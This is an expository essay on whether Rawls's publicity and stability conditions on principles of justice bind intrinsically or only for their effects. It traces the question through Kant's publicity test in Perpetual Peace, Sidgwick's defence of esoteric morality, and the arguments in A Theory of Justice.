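# Rawls's publicity and stability conditions: do they bind for their own sake or for their effects?

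## What publicity and stability require, and the two ways of reading them

Publicity and stability are two conditions that the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) placed on principles of justice. Publicity requires that citizens know and accept the principles that govern their society, and know that others do too. Stability requires that people who live under just institutions develop a lasting desire to uphold them. Philosophers who accept both conditions can disagree about why they bind. On one view, a society owes it to its members, as free and equal persons, to be open with them and to rest on their reasoned support, whatever the consequences. On the other, the conditions bind because secrecy and disaffection tend to cause harm, so they would not bind where violating them did no harm.

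Both conditions come from the theory that Rawls (1971) proposed in *A Theory of Justice* as a rival to utilitarianism, the doctrine that a society should arrange its institutions to produce the greatest total or average well-being. Rawls applied his theory mainly to what he called the basic structure of society, rather than to single acts or individual characters. The basic structure consists of the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, including property and the family, which shape what people can expect from life.

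### The original position

Rawls asked which principles people would agree on if none of them could rig the choice. He called this imagined situation the original position. The parties stand behind a "veil of ignorance", which means they do not know their class, talents, generation, or even their religion and aims in life. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology, including how people come to care about justice or fail to. Each party wants as large a share as possible of the goods that serve almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Since nobody can tell which principle would favour him, an argument that persuades one party persuades them all. Rawls meant the device to combine limits on argument that most people already accept, for instance that being rich is no reason to call welfare taxes unjust.

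Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives in their later wording. Under the first, every citizen has an equal claim to an adequate set of basic rights and liberties, compatible with the same set for everyone else. Under the second, inequalities of wealth and position are just only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

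The dispute over publicity and stability depends little on the content of these principles. A utilitarian society could teach the principle of utility in its schools and try to win people's loyalty to it. Rawls granted that publicity and his other formal conditions exclude none of the traditional conceptions of justice.

Rawls's idea of a *well-ordered society* matters more. Members of such a society accept the same principles of justice, know that the others do, and have good reason to think its institutions satisfy them. Rawls admitted that existing societies are seldom like this, because people dispute what is just. He uses the idea to compare conceptions of justice, asking of each how a society would fare if everyone openly lived by it.

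The members of such a society are *free and equal persons*. Each can form, revise and pursue her own aims, and each has a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms and act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that these "moral powers" are capacities, which people of bad character can also have. Equality rests on the same capacities. Rawls did not rank people's aims, and he presumed that everyone can understand and act on whatever principles the parties adopt, which means that a government can explain itself to them.

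### Publicity

Rawls wrote that the parties in the original position suppose that everyone will know about the principles "all that he would know if their acceptance were the result of an agreement". People who have made an agreement know its terms, know that the other side knows them, and know that the other side knows that they know.

Suppose the committee of a housing cooperative gives vacant flats to the members who need them most, and measures need on a points scale. The scale is public if the committee posts it in the hallway, where everyone reads it and sees the others reading it, but not if the committee applies it faithfully and keeps it in a drawer. In an intermediate case, the committee writes to each member privately, so that each supposes she alone has heard. Every member then knows the rule, but none can appeal to it in front of the others confident that they will recognise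 it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) distinguishes this general knowledge from mutual knowledge, and Rawls requires mutual knowledge. He separated publicity from a related condition, universality, on the same ground, since everyone could understand and follow a principle without anyone realising that everyone did.

The publicity condition forbids deception as well as silence. It rules out even a soothing "noble lie" about the bases of social life. But it concerns the principles of justice and whether institutions satisfy them, so it allows many ordinary secrets. A secret ballot, for example, is compatible with it as long as everyone knows that the ballots are secret and why.

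The publicity condition comes with a stricter demand that rules be *public rules*, meaning that people can know what the rules require of them and others can check compliance well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of litter in a park. Nobody can watch every walker, but anyone can see from the grass whether people generally take their rubbish home. A principle that everyone knows can still fail this demand if what it asks is too vague to act on or too hidden to verify.

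### Stability

For Rawls, stability is first of all a property of a conception of justice, which should, in his phrase, "generate its own support". This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which a stable regime is one that lasts. When a society's institutions embody the principles, the people who live under them tend to acquire a matching sense of justice and a desire to act on it. Such a society may change a great deal, as long as its citizens care enough about just institutions to restore them after a war or a slump.

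Suppose the members of the cooperative take turns cleaning the stairs, and one winter the rota collapses because half of them have flu. In spring they restart it without being asked, because they have come to think it fair and don't want to live off their neighbours' work. This makes the rota stable in Rawls's sense. If they had restarted it just as promptly because the landlord fines absentees, or because two feuding families each feared what the other would do without it, their sense of fairness would have played no part in its survival. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a larger version of the feud, a stand-off between equal armies, to illustrate the kind of durability that did not interest Rawls. He later called the kind he wanted *stability for the right reasons*, meaning that citizens support the principles out of their own reasoned conviction, and for reasons that the principles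 themselves affirm.

Some conceptions would fail the stability condition because they ask more than people would keep up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a duty to care for every stranger as much as for oneself and one's family. Stability is also a matter of degree, and the parties in the original position compare rival conceptions by it. They take publicity as given, assessing each conception on the assumption that the society would publicly acknowledge it. This does not yet explain why either condition binds, since one can still ask why Rawls set up the choice in this way.

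Stability for the right reasons requires publicity, because citizens cannot give reasoned support to principles that officials hide from them. A society that conceals its principles lacks this stability however long it lasts. But a society can meet the publicity condition and still lack this stability. Everyone may know and accept the principles, and know that the others do, but accept them only as a truce that each side would drop once it felt strong enough to win.

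### The intrinsic and the instrumental reading

On the *intrinsic reading*, a condition binds regardless of its effects, because meeting it is part of treating persons as free and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the original position attributes this view of publicity to Rawls. On this view, people who can reason about justice should not have to be deceived about the bases of their society to live together on fair terms.

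On the *instrumental reading*, a condition binds only so far as meeting it tends to produce good outcomes. The entry on publicity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives such an argument. People support institutions more readily when they can see that the institutions are just, so anyone who wants just institutions to last has reason to choose principles that make clear demands and let people check whether those demands are met. In this argument, citizens' support matters only because it makes institutions last, and lasting matters only if the institutions meet other standards, such as treating citizens justly.

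A philosopher can read the two conditions differently. She might think that concealment wrongs people in itself, but that reasoned support matters only because police are expensive and unreliable. Rawls's 1971 arguments give some support to each reading.

The intrinsic reading is a moral claim, not a claim about which codes deserve the name of morality. It implies that a ruler who governs by secret principles wrongs his subjects even if he does not call those principles a morality. Rawls found a version of the publicity condition in *The Moral Point of View* (1958), a book on the concept of morality in which Kurt Baier stipulates that morality must be teachable to everyone. Rawls adopted the condition but refused to defend it by definition, writing that a definition by itself "cannot settle any fundamental question". He noticed that his formal conditions together exclude egoism, which gives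 them moral force. He concluded that their defence must rest on the reasonableness of the whole theory to which they belong, rather than on the analysis of a concept.

On the intrinsic reading, publicity is something each person can claim, rather than one more good to bring about. A utilitarian could widen her theory to count knowing the terms of one's life as valuable in itself, alongside happiness. She would then want as much of this knowledge in the world as possible, and secrecy might be the way to get it. For example, a government might be able to be open with ten provinces only if it deceives an eleventh of the same size about the principles that govern it. On her theory, the openness in ten provinces outweighs the deception in one, and the people of the eleventh have no further complaint. But if each person has a claim to publicity, they do have a complaint, which the gain elsewhere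 does not answer. Their claim may still give way, because Rawls held that an injustice is tolerable when it is necessary to avoid a greater one, but the deception would remain an injustice to them.

This matters for two further arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One appeals to political autonomy, a citizen's interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints she lives under. Critics deny that people have this interest, or that it is strong enough to justify the restraints Rawls bases on it. The other appeals to civic friendship, the good that citizens share when they knowingly maintain just institutions together, much as players in an orchestra share a performance only if they can hear one another. Neither argument is about making institutions last, but autonomy and friendship are also things one can promote. The arguments therefore support the intrinsic reading only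 if they describe something a state owes to each citizen, rather than something it would be good to have more of.

### Holding the results fixed

We can separate the two readings by imagining two societies with the same results for each citizen, including liberties, income, safety, happiness, and the risks of later abuse, error and scandal. In one society everyone knows the principles of justice, while in the other officials apply the same principles but keep them secret. If there is still something to object to in the secretive society, publicity matters for some reason besides its effects. Otherwise, it matters only for its effects.

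The cooperative's committee keeps its scale in a drawer, but it houses the same people in the same flats as it would with the scale on the wall. The question is whether a member would have grounds to object if she found out about the drawer, though she may never do so.

When the test is applied to stability, how long a society lasts must be held fixed, because it is itself a result. Both societies last equally long and recover equally well from shocks, but one is sustained by its citizens' sense of justice and the other by a flawless police force or a story about its origins that nobody thinks to doubt. The test removes reasoned support from the second society. An instrumentalist who has no complaint in the case of publicity should have none here either, unless he has some special reason.

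The test has two weaknesses. First, people's reactions to secret government come from a world in which secret governments often behave badly, and asking people to imagine equal risks may not change those reactions. An instrumentalist can therefore explain any lingering unease as a useful habit of distrust that persists where it isn't needed. Second, the test has to exclude publicity itself from the "results", or there would be nothing to remove. A remaining complaint is therefore evidence against the plain instrumental reading, but not against the widened utilitarianism that counts public knowledge as one good among others. Challenging that view requires the case of the eleven provinces.

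Someone might also deny that the results could ever be equal. Among the goods that everyone wants, Rawls included the social bases of self-respect, meaning features of institutions that let people be confident that their society respects them. A citizen whose rulers deceive her arguably lacks one of these, even if she feels fine. But this brings back the original dispute, because we would still have to decide whether her lack is another bad effect of secrecy or just the wrong of secrecy described differently.

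### Three questions about any arrangement

Disputes about particular governments often conflate several questions, including whether the arrangement violates the condition at all. That depends on the definitions. A ministry that hides troop movements is not necessarily hiding its principles of justice, but the cooperative's private letters fall short of publicity even though every member knows the rule.

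It is a separate question whether the violation counts against the arrangement apart from its effects. Here the fixed-results test does its work.

If it does count, the next question is what kind of fault it is. It may be an injustice, which would be serious because Rawls held that people must reform or abolish unjust institutions however efficient they are. It may instead be a lack of legitimacy, the right to impose rules on people by force. The committee could allocate every flat justly and still lack the right to decide for members it keeps uninformed. Or the fault may be the loss of some other value, such as civic friendship, which even a just and legitimate society might lack.

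Once these questions are separated, some apparent allies turn out to disagree. A philosopher who denies that a secretive, well-run government is unjust need not be an instrumentalist. She may think the government is illegitimate, or that it fails its citizens in a way that justice does not cover. G. A. Cohen later claimed that publicity constrains only "rules of regulation", the rules a society adopts for their expected effects, and not justice itself. His claim is about the kind of fault, and it leaves those other complaints open. A utilitarian can admit that secret rule violates Rawls's condition and still ask why the violation matters.

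## Kant's publicity test and Sidgwick's defence of secrecy, 1795 to 1907

Before Rawls, Immanuel Kant and Henry Sidgwick disagreed about whether secrecy matters in itself. Kant (1724–1804) held that a political plan is unjust if it works only while it stays secret. Sidgwick, an English utilitarian, held in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published 1874, seventh edition 1907) that an act that would be wrong if done openly can be right if done in secret.

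### Kant's test

Kant stated his test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay on how states could end war for good. He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, including his purpose. A minister who promises aid to an ally but means to withdraw it once it becomes costly acts on the maxim of keeping promises only while they suit him.

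Kant thought that we can conceive of justice only as something publicly known, so any claim of right must be one that its author could make in public. He also gave a more practical reason for this test. Suppose a ruler cannot reveal his maxim without wrecking his plan, because everyone would be bound to oppose it. Kant thought that opposition so general and predictable could arise only because the maxim threatens everyone with injustice.

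Kant's test requires only that someone could announce his maxim, not that he does. The housing committee that keeps its points scale secret violates Rawls's publicity condition, but it passes Kant's test if it could publish the scale without upsetting its plans. Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, finds a stronger demand in Kant's moral philosophy, a duty not to keep one's maxims secret. If that is right, Kant was closer to Rawls than the test alone suggests.

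Passing the test is also necessary but not sufficient for a maxim to be right. Kant explained that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide his plans, so even his wrong maxims can pass.

Kant also claimed, as a positive principle, that maxims that *need* publicity to achieve their end agree with both right and politics. *Publicity (I)* (2009), a blog post on Kant's politics, criticises the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for omitting this principle. Kant reasoned that a policy which works only in the open must depend on the public's trust, and that a government wins trust by respecting people's rights and serving their happiness. But a tyrant who threatens to burn the villages of deserters also needs publicity, because the threat can only deter soldiers who hear about it. Kant put off developing the principle to another occasion, and it is hard to see how he could have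 defended it against such cases.

### The rebellion example

Kant's main example is rebellion against a tyrant. He granted that the tyrant has violated the people's rights and that deposing him would do him no injustice, but he still thought rebellion wrong.

Kant tested the maxim of rebellion by asking whether a people about to found a state would dare announce that they will sometimes use force against its head. If they wrote this into the constitution, they would be claiming lawful power over him. He would then not be the head of state, and they would not have founded a state at all. They would therefore have to hide the maxim, and Kant concluded that it is wrong. The ruler can openly declare that he will execute the ringleaders of any revolt, even if they believe that he broke the fundamental law first, because his power is irresistible and the announcement cannot spoil his plan.

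As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument assumes that a person whom the people may sometimes coerce is not really the head of state, and that no state can exist without a head whom the people may never coerce. Constitutions that let legislatures and courts remove a president give some reason to doubt these assumptions.

Kant had used the same reasoning two years before he formulated the test. *A Weapon of Mass Distraction* (Silvestrini 2026) describes how Kant applied it to England, where the settlement of 1688 did not mention what the people could do if a monarch violated it. Kant said that the revolutionaries drove out James II and then invented the story that he had abdicated voluntarily, because claiming a right to depose him would have made their constitution contradict itself.

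Respect plays no part in any of this. Kant did not argue that conspirators wrong the ruler or their fellow citizens by keeping them in the dark. His complaint is that the plan defeats itself when announced. His international examples work in much the same way:

- A state that announces it will break its treaties whenever its survival is at stake finds no allies.
- A state that announces it will attack any neighbour that grows too strong brings on the attack it fears.
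- A large state that announces it will swallow a small one lying between its provinces drives the other small states to unite, or tempts its rivals to fight over the prey.

In each case other states learn of the plan and take countermeasures. Yet Kant's general statement of the test seems to be about whether an ideal and rational public would accept a maxim instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kant never explained how the two ideas are connected.

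Kant did have the materials for a test based on respect. In the same appendix he distinguished benevolence, which is a conditional duty, from respect for people's rights, which is unconditional. He warned that politicians like to treat all their duties as benevolence because this lets them hand people's rights over to their superiors. Formosa, in *'All Politics must bend its knee before Right'*, draws on another essay, in which Kant calls a law unjust if a whole people could not possibly consent to it, such as one that reserves government to a hereditary class. On Formosa's reading, publicity matters because open criticism allows citizens to see, by their own reason, that the coercion they live under is right. This is much closer to the intrinsic reading, but it relies mainly on possible consent, and a whole people could presumably consent to some secrecy.

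Scholars also dispute how much weight Kant put on publicity. *Kant and the Two Principles of Publicity* (2020) treats it as the idea that unifies his political writings. *Publicity (I)* doubts that the test is the political counterpart of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. Its reason is that the *Doctrine of Right*, his main work of political philosophy, opens with a principle about equal freedom and does not mention publicity there.

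### Irresistible power and the police raid

If a maxim fails the test only when announcing it would defeat the plan, the result depends on how powerful the planner is. Formosa concludes that a head of state with irresistible power can then publicly proclaim any injustice he can enforce. Kant could answer that passing the test does not show that a maxim is just, so he need not call the despot just. But the test is then useless against the people who can do the most harm.

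The same dependence on power undermines his verdict on rebellion. Formosa notes that a strong rebel party facing a weak government could publish its aims and still win. Two groups with the same grievance would then get different results from the test because one has more men. Formosa thinks Kant had a better argument against revolution that doesn't rely on secrecy. When a people and its ruler disagree about their rights, no higher judge can settle the dispute, and people who take up arms make themselves judges in their own case.

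The test also rules out plans that seem just. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state fighting a local mafia. If the police announce the date of a raid, the gangsters hide and the raid achieves nothing. A maxim that includes the date therefore fails the test, though few people would say that a surprise raid wrongs the gangsters.

The natural reply is to state the maxim more generally. The police lose nothing by announcing that they sometimes raid suspected gangs without warning. In *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority*, Skerker (2018) argues similarly that many police, military and intelligence operations can survive disclosure "at a certain level of generality". He allows that states must keep a few permissible operations secret, because disclosure would endanger them or the people carrying them out.

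Kant gave no rule for how general a maxim should be, and almost any plan passes his publicity test if its author describes it vaguely enough. Suppose that judges aim at civil peace but let people believe they aim at justice, because people then accept their rulings more readily. Announcing this would defeat the plan. But the judges could announce a broader maxim, that officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever this best serves the real goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that publishing the broader maxim would not defeat it. One may doubt this, since citizens who heard it might well wonder whether their courts really aim at justice. If the entry is right, though, Kant's test permits a deception about the bases of social life that Rawls's condition forbids.

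The entry takes its repair from the philosopher David Luban, who proposes that an announced plan's failure counts against it only if the reaction that defeats it has at least some moral justification. Small states are justified in uniting against a conqueror, while gangsters are not justified in running from the police. The repaired test gives the right answer in both cases. But to apply it we must already know who is justified, and Kant had offered the test as an easy way to detect injustice. After the repair, a plan's need for secrecy is at most evidence of an injustice that has some other source.

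### Sidgwick on lying and celibacy

Sidgwick started from exceptions to ordinary moral rules. Suppose a man lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. A utilitarian may approve, because misleading the questioner is useful, and if people come to distrust all such answers, the ballot becomes more secret. These reasons apply to every voter, so the man is following a more complicated rule about truthfulness, which a utilitarian would be glad for everyone to adopt. The exception therefore doesn't need to be kept secret.

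Sidgwick then turned to a harder kind of exception, in which a person thinks it right to do something he would not want others to do, because he believes they won't do it. For example, an army marching across a bridge may break it, though a single traveller can cross without damaging it. Such conduct seems to violate Kant's principle that one must be able to will one's maxim as a universal law. Sidgwick accepted this principle only in the weak form that an act right for one person must be right for everyone in some class to which he belongs. He saw no reason why that class could not be people who believe, on good grounds, that few others will act as they do.

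Sidgwick illustrated this with celibacy. If everyone refused to have children, humanity would die out, which for a utilitarian who values human happiness would be the greatest of crimes. Yet hardly anyone blames a person for staying single, because the desire to marry is strong enough to keep up the population. We can also say openly that celibacy is permissible, because the desire to marry does not depend on a belief that celibacy is wrong and so would not weaken.

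Lying is different, even if we assume that universal lying would be just as disastrous. Most people are held back from lying by a moral sentiment that includes the conviction that lying is wrong for anyone in similar circumstances. If people generally recognised that they may lie when they like, the sentiment would, in Sidgwick's words, "decay and vanish". The occasional useful lie depends on other people's belief that such lies are wrong, so a utilitarian who approves of one has a reason to keep his approval to himself.

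Sidgwick concluded that the rightness of an act can depend on how many people know of it. It may be right:

1. to do something, and recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it openly;
2. to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another;
3. to do in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do in front of everyone;
4. to do, if one can count on perfect secrecy, what it would be wrong to recommend even by private advice or example.

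This is an *esoteric morality*, one which itself implies that some people ought not to accept it or be told about it. Sidgwick admitted that ordinary people reject the idea, and that most would deny that secrecy can make a bad act good. He thought their denial was useful because social disapproval cannot deter wrongdoing that nobody discovers, which gives society good reason not to encourage concealment, and because concealment damages a person's habits of truthfulness.

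Sidgwick therefore argued, in a book that went through several editions, that utilitarians should also keep fairly quiet about the idea that hiding an act can make it right. If that proves difficult, it may be best for common sense to reject the doctrine. He added that a utilitarian might even hope that most people avoid utilitarianism altogether, because its calculations are vague and complicated and most people would probably apply it badly. Bernard Williams later condemned this view as "Government House utilitarianism", while De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend it in *Secrecy in consequentialism*.

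Sidgwick also differed from Kant on rebellion. He thought that rebellions are sometimes morally necessary, but that governments should still resist them vigorously and punish the leaders of those that fail, since otherwise people would rebel without sufficient cause. Such repression needs strong support from people who believe that rebels are wrong, and not just that they misjudged their chances. So it may be best for one person to rebel and for everyone else to blame him. An enlightened utilitarian could not sincerely join in the blame, but he might think it useful not to challenge those who do. Kant took the rebels' need for secrecy as proof that they were wrong, whereas Sidgwick separated the question of whether they are wrong from the question of whether people should believe so.

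### Who the public is

Sidgwick's argument about lying assumes that not everyone is an enlightened utilitarian. If everyone were, a man could not justify a lie by saying that few others would tell it, because everyone in his position would reason the same way and tell it too. Sidgwick wrote that in such a community "this swarm of perplexities and paradoxes would vanish", and he thought every enlightened utilitarian must want that community to exist. He defended secrecy for societies whose members differ widely in intellectual and moral development.

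According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adrian Piper doubts that even enlightened utilitarians would escape the pressure towards secrecy. If everyone knows that everyone else keeps a promise only when they calculate that doing so is best, nobody can rely on promises, and people find it hard to coordinate. They would do better if they did not know this about one another. It is less clear how people who all reason alike could keep such a secret from one another.

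Sidgwick thought that even in actual societies a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that secretly breaking a generally useful rule would do no harm on the whole. When a profession quietly relaxes a rule that the rest of society upholds, he expected an enlightened utilitarian to try to end the conflict in most cases, usually by having the ordinary rule enforced, because such relaxations tend to serve the convenience of the people who make them. But all his cautions concern the harm that secrecy may do. The intrinsic reading claims that people kept in ignorance have a complaint even when secrecy does no harm, and Sidgwick nowhere suggested this.

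Rawls traced the publicity condition to Kant, but he could not simply borrow Kant's argument for it. The examples in *Perpetual Peace* give a ruler no reason to be open once nobody can resist him. Such a ruler would still have an unconditional duty to respect people's rights, but Kant did not show that the publicity test follows from that duty.

Sidgwick thought the case for secrecy would disappear in an ideal community. Rawls's well-ordered society, whose members openly share their principles, resembles that community. Sidgwick could therefore agree with Rawls about such a society and still recommend secrecy in his own. To answer him, a follower of Rawls has to explain why a condition designed for a society with shared principles should also bind officials where people disagree about morality.

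## A Theory of Justice, 1971: support for both readings

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asked which principles people would choose for a society where everyone knows the principles. This condition rules out Sidgwick's secret exceptions. Whether it answers Sidgwick depends on why Rawls imposed it. He gave reasons in several parts of the book, some about the good effects of openness and others about respect for persons, but he did not rank them.

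### Public rules and public principles

In section 10, Rawls treated an institution as a public system of rules, though he admitted that actual institutions sometimes fall short of this. One effect of making the rules public is that participants know what limits on conduct to expect of one another. Rawls described a similar effect when he said that it is often better to apply unjust laws consistently, because people who know what the laws demand can at least try to protect themselves.

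Rawls also allowed part of an institution to have rules that only its own members know, provided the rules serve generally accepted ends and don't adversely affect anyone outside. In the housing cooperative, a gardening group could keep its planting rules to itself, but the committee could not keep the points scale for flats secret, because the scale affects every member. The ban on adverse effects sounds instrumental, but Rawls also assumed a general understanding that the group may make its own rules, so the cooperative's other members know about the arrangement even when they don't know its details.

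In section 23, Rawls makes publicity one of five formal conditions on principles of justice. The other four are generality (principles contain no proper names), universality (they hold for everyone), ordering (they rank conflicting claims) and finality (there is no higher standard to appeal to). Under universality, Rawls rules out any principle that is reasonable to follow only when others follow a different one. This already excludes Sidgwick's useful lie, which works only because most people believe such lies are wrong. In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) concludes that the ban on esoteric morality is part of Rawls's universality condition and that his publicity condition requires something more.

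Rawls wrote of the publicity condition that general awareness of the principles "should have desirable effects and support the stability of social cooperation". An instrumentalist can read "should" as a forecast, so that we want publicity because it will probably do good. But Rawls may have meant it as a requirement that the parties choose principles which do good once everyone knows that everyone accepts them. In that case he had already settled on publicity, and the effects only help the parties decide between principles. The context favours this second reading, because he went on to say that the point of the condition is to have the parties evaluate conceptions of justice as publicly acknowledged. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence for the instrumental reading than it seems.

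Near the start of the book, Rawls suggests that the idea of a contract implies publicity. But his contract is hypothetical, so calling it a contract doesn't give a reason for publicity. A government could rule people on exactly the terms they would have accepted without telling them what the terms are.

### The argument against utility

Rawls used publicity most in section 29, where he compared his two principles with the principle of average utility. He began with the strains of commitment, his term for the requirement that the parties be able to keep their agreement even if it turns out badly for them. He doubted that anyone could promise in good faith to accept a lifelong loss of freedom for the sake of other people's gains. He then argued that people tend to support whatever affirms their own good. The two principles affirm everyone's good, while the principle of utility can require the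 less fortunate to accept lower prospects for their whole lives, which they would do willingly only if they had unusually strong sympathy for others.

His next argument, from self-respect, can be set out in steps:

1. The parties are choosing a principle that their society will publicly accept and follow as its basic charter.
2. They want to secure their self-respect, the sense that one's plan of life is worth carrying out, because without it people take little satisfaction in any plan.
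3. People normally keep this sense only if they feel that others respect what they are trying to do.
4. The principle of utility may require people who are already badly off to accept still lower prospects so that others can gain more.
5. If these people know that their society regards the others' gains as a sufficient reason, they will find it harder to be confident of their own worth.
6. A society that publicly follows the two principles guarantees basic liberties to all and allows only inequalities that benefit everyone, so it gives its members firmer support for their self-respect.
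7. The parties therefore have a reason to prefer the two principles to utility.

The fifth step is a claim about psychology, and Rawls offered little evidence for it beyond saying that such a loss of self-respect is natural. He conceded that utilitarianism does not imply that the losers' aims are trivial. He thought the loss especially likely where people cooperate for the good of individuals, rather than to preserve religious or cultural values that everyone has a duty to maintain. A utilitarian could answer that her society does respect everyone, because it gives each person's well-being the same weight. Rawls replied in section 76 that this is weak concern compared with a guarantee that nobody's claims will be overridden for the sake of a larger sum, and people whose claims had been overridden would probably agree.

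A better utilitarian answer is that if self-respect matters this much to well-being, the utilitarian principle already covers it and supports equal liberties wherever they raise average utility. Rawls accepted this, but said that the utilitarian may not raise average utility by encouraging people to adopt and apply non-utilitarian principles. If people lose some self-esteem when their society openly adopts utilitarianism, he wrote, that loss is "an unavoidable cost of the utilitarian scheme".

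Suppose, using invented numbers, that average well-being would be 85 in a society that openly follows the principle of utility, 90 in one that openly follows the two principles, and 95 in one that teaches the two principles while its officials secretly break them whenever this does more good. A utilitarian who was free to use secrecy would choose the third society. The publicity condition prohibits that option, so even parties who cared only about average well-being would choose the two principles, at 90, over utility, at 85.

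Rawls thought it would be a mistake to call that choice utilitarian. He defined utilitarianism as the view that utility is the correct principle for a society's *public* conception of justice. By this definition the philosopher Richard Brandt was not a utilitarian. Brandt held that the best moral code is the publicly recognised one that maximises average utility, but he did not think the code had to include the principle of utility.

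Sidgwick would have had no reason to accept this definition. He could say that utility determines what is right and also settles the separate question of which principles to teach. Rawls would then have shown him only that the two principles may be good ones to teach. The appeal to a definition is also a little awkward for Rawls, who had refused six sections earlier to defend his formal conditions by definition. As Eggleston points out, the publicity condition does not by itself disqualify utilitarianism for Rawls. But it makes a society that adopts the principle of utility bear the disadvantages of doing so openly. Whether that is fair to utilitarians depends on the reason for the condition, and later consequentialists have charged that the condition begs the question against them.

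### Self-respect and the expression of respect

The self-respect argument takes publicity as its first premise rather than arguing for it. If only effects matter, the argument can even favour secrecy. The losers in the utilitarian society lose confidence because they know the principle that governs them, and they might keep their self-respect if officials hid it. Anyone who valued publicity only as a means to self-esteem would then have to recommend hiding the principle.

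If self-respect has to rest on the truth, it can support publicity. A deceived citizen wrongly believes that her society honours her claims, so her confidence is mistaken even if it is pleasant. Rawls came close to this thought when he wrote that a conception of justice should "publicly express men's respect for one another". The housing committee can treat its members fairly in secret, but doing so would not publicly express respect for them. If a just society owes its members this expression of respect, then publicity is part of what it owes them, apart from any effects it has.

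This passage supports the intrinsic reading as well as any in the book, but Rawls immediately went on to describe an effect. He wrote that by expressing respect publicly, people secure a sense of their own value, which it is rational for them to do.

In the preface to the revised edition (1999), Rawls admitted that in 1971 he had left it ambiguous whether "primary goods", the goods that any rational person is presumed to want, are goods because of human psychology alone or depend on a moral conception of the person. He now chose the moral conception, describing primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. Self-respect is one of these goods. If it is only something people generally want, publicity is useful where it happens to help them get it. If citizens need it because of their status, one can argue that they need other people's actual recognition, which a successful deception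 cannot give them. Rawls did not draw this conclusion in the preface, but his correction makes it easier to draw.

In section 40 Rawls offered a Kantian interpretation of his theory, on which people act autonomously when they act on principles they would choose as free and equal rational beings. Sidgwick had objected to Kant that a scoundrel chooses his life as freely as a saint does, so a bad life should express a person's nature as well as a good one. Rawls replied that equal persons must choose their principles together, and that the scoundrel's principles express this freedom only if the others would agree to them.

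This suggests an argument for publicity that does not depend on self-esteem or social peace. People can act from a principle only if they know it. Citizens under secret principles may do everything the principles require, but they do it out of habit or because someone told them to, so their compliance does not express their nature as free and equal persons.

This argument supports only part of the publicity condition, though. To act from a principle, a person must know it but need not know that everyone else knows it too, so the committee's private letters would be enough. The support for mutual knowledge comes from the beginning of the book, where Rawls wrote that members of a just society can tell one another that they are cooperating on terms they would agree to if they were free and equal and fairly placed. They can say this with confidence only if they share knowledge of the terms.

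### The parties' reasons and the theorist's reasons

Perhaps these passages are compatible because the parties in the original position value publicity for its effects, while the theorist imposes it out of respect for persons. Rawls gave the parties no moral motives, partly to keep the problem of choice clear, so their preferences are prudential. The theorist, who may be Rawls or any reader who uses the original position, decides how to describe the parties' situation and can build moral ideas into the description.

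There is good evidence that Rawls had such a division in mind. After explaining how people who follow the two principles express respect for one another, he added that he was not claiming the parties are moved by "the ethical propriety of this idea". At the end of the book, he said he had deliberately kept the moral elements of the original position out of his description of the parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theorist's reason might be that free and equal persons should be able to accept the principles behind their institutions as morally justified, because otherwise society coerces them for reasons they cannot accept.

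The division explains why Rawls could write so much about prudence in section 29 without committing himself to the instrumental reading. The parties also choose religious liberty out of self-interest, because each wants to protect whatever convictions she turns out to have. This doesn't show that Rawls objected to religious persecution only because allowing it is imprudent.

Rawls also has the parties assume that their principles will be public, rather than letting them choose whether to make them so. His list of ways to vary the original position includes dropping publicity from the formal conditions, so he saw that it was optional. The parties know enough about psychology and politics to judge whether openness has good effects. If it mattered only for those effects, Rawls could have left the decision to them. He didn't, which suggests that he did not want publicity to depend on their calculations.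 An instrumentalist can reply that he was simplifying, as he often did, by stipulating something that nearly always has the best results.

But if the parties never choose publicity, the value they place on its effects cannot justify it. They care how each principle would work when everyone knows it, which gives them a reason to choose one public principle over another. The theorist alone must therefore justify publicity.

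Rawls's own reasons are mixed. He made the remark about mutual expectations in section 10 in his own voice, not the parties'. In the last section of the book, he explained that publicity allows people to justify their conduct to everyone else "without self-defeating or other disturbing consequences". Justifying ourselves to others sounds like something we owe them, but disturbing consequences are effects. So we cannot assign all the talk of effects to the parties and all the talk of respect to Rawls himself.

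Respect for persons also does not obviously require publicity in particular. A theorist who regards people as equals has a clearer reason to hide their wealth and talents from the parties, since nobody should get better terms because he was born rich. But parties who are equal and impartial in this way could still choose principles for an administrator to apply without making them public. To rule that out, the theorist has to hold that people have a claim to know the terms they live under, as well as a claim to fair terms. The passages on autonomy and on expressing respect could support such a claim. But when Rawls introduced the publicity condition, he said only that it arises naturally from a contract theory and is implicit in Kant's categorical imperative.

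The publicity condition governs what the parties in the original position assume when they choose principles, but it does not directly require an official in a divided society to reveal the principles he acts on. The closest requirement is the duty of mutual respect, which Rawls thought the parties would accept. This duty requires people to be willing to explain the grounds of their actions, especially when they overrule someone else's claims. It could apply to Sidgwick's enlightened official even where most people reject utilitarianism. But it requires less than making one's principles public, and the parties accept it to protect their own self-respect.

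### Is stability a condition or a ranking?

Stability enters the argument through what the parties know about psychology and is not one of the five formal conditions. Rawls said that, other things equal, the parties will choose the more stable conception. He called a conception seriously defective if people could not acquire the desire to act on it, but also said that stability is not decisive.

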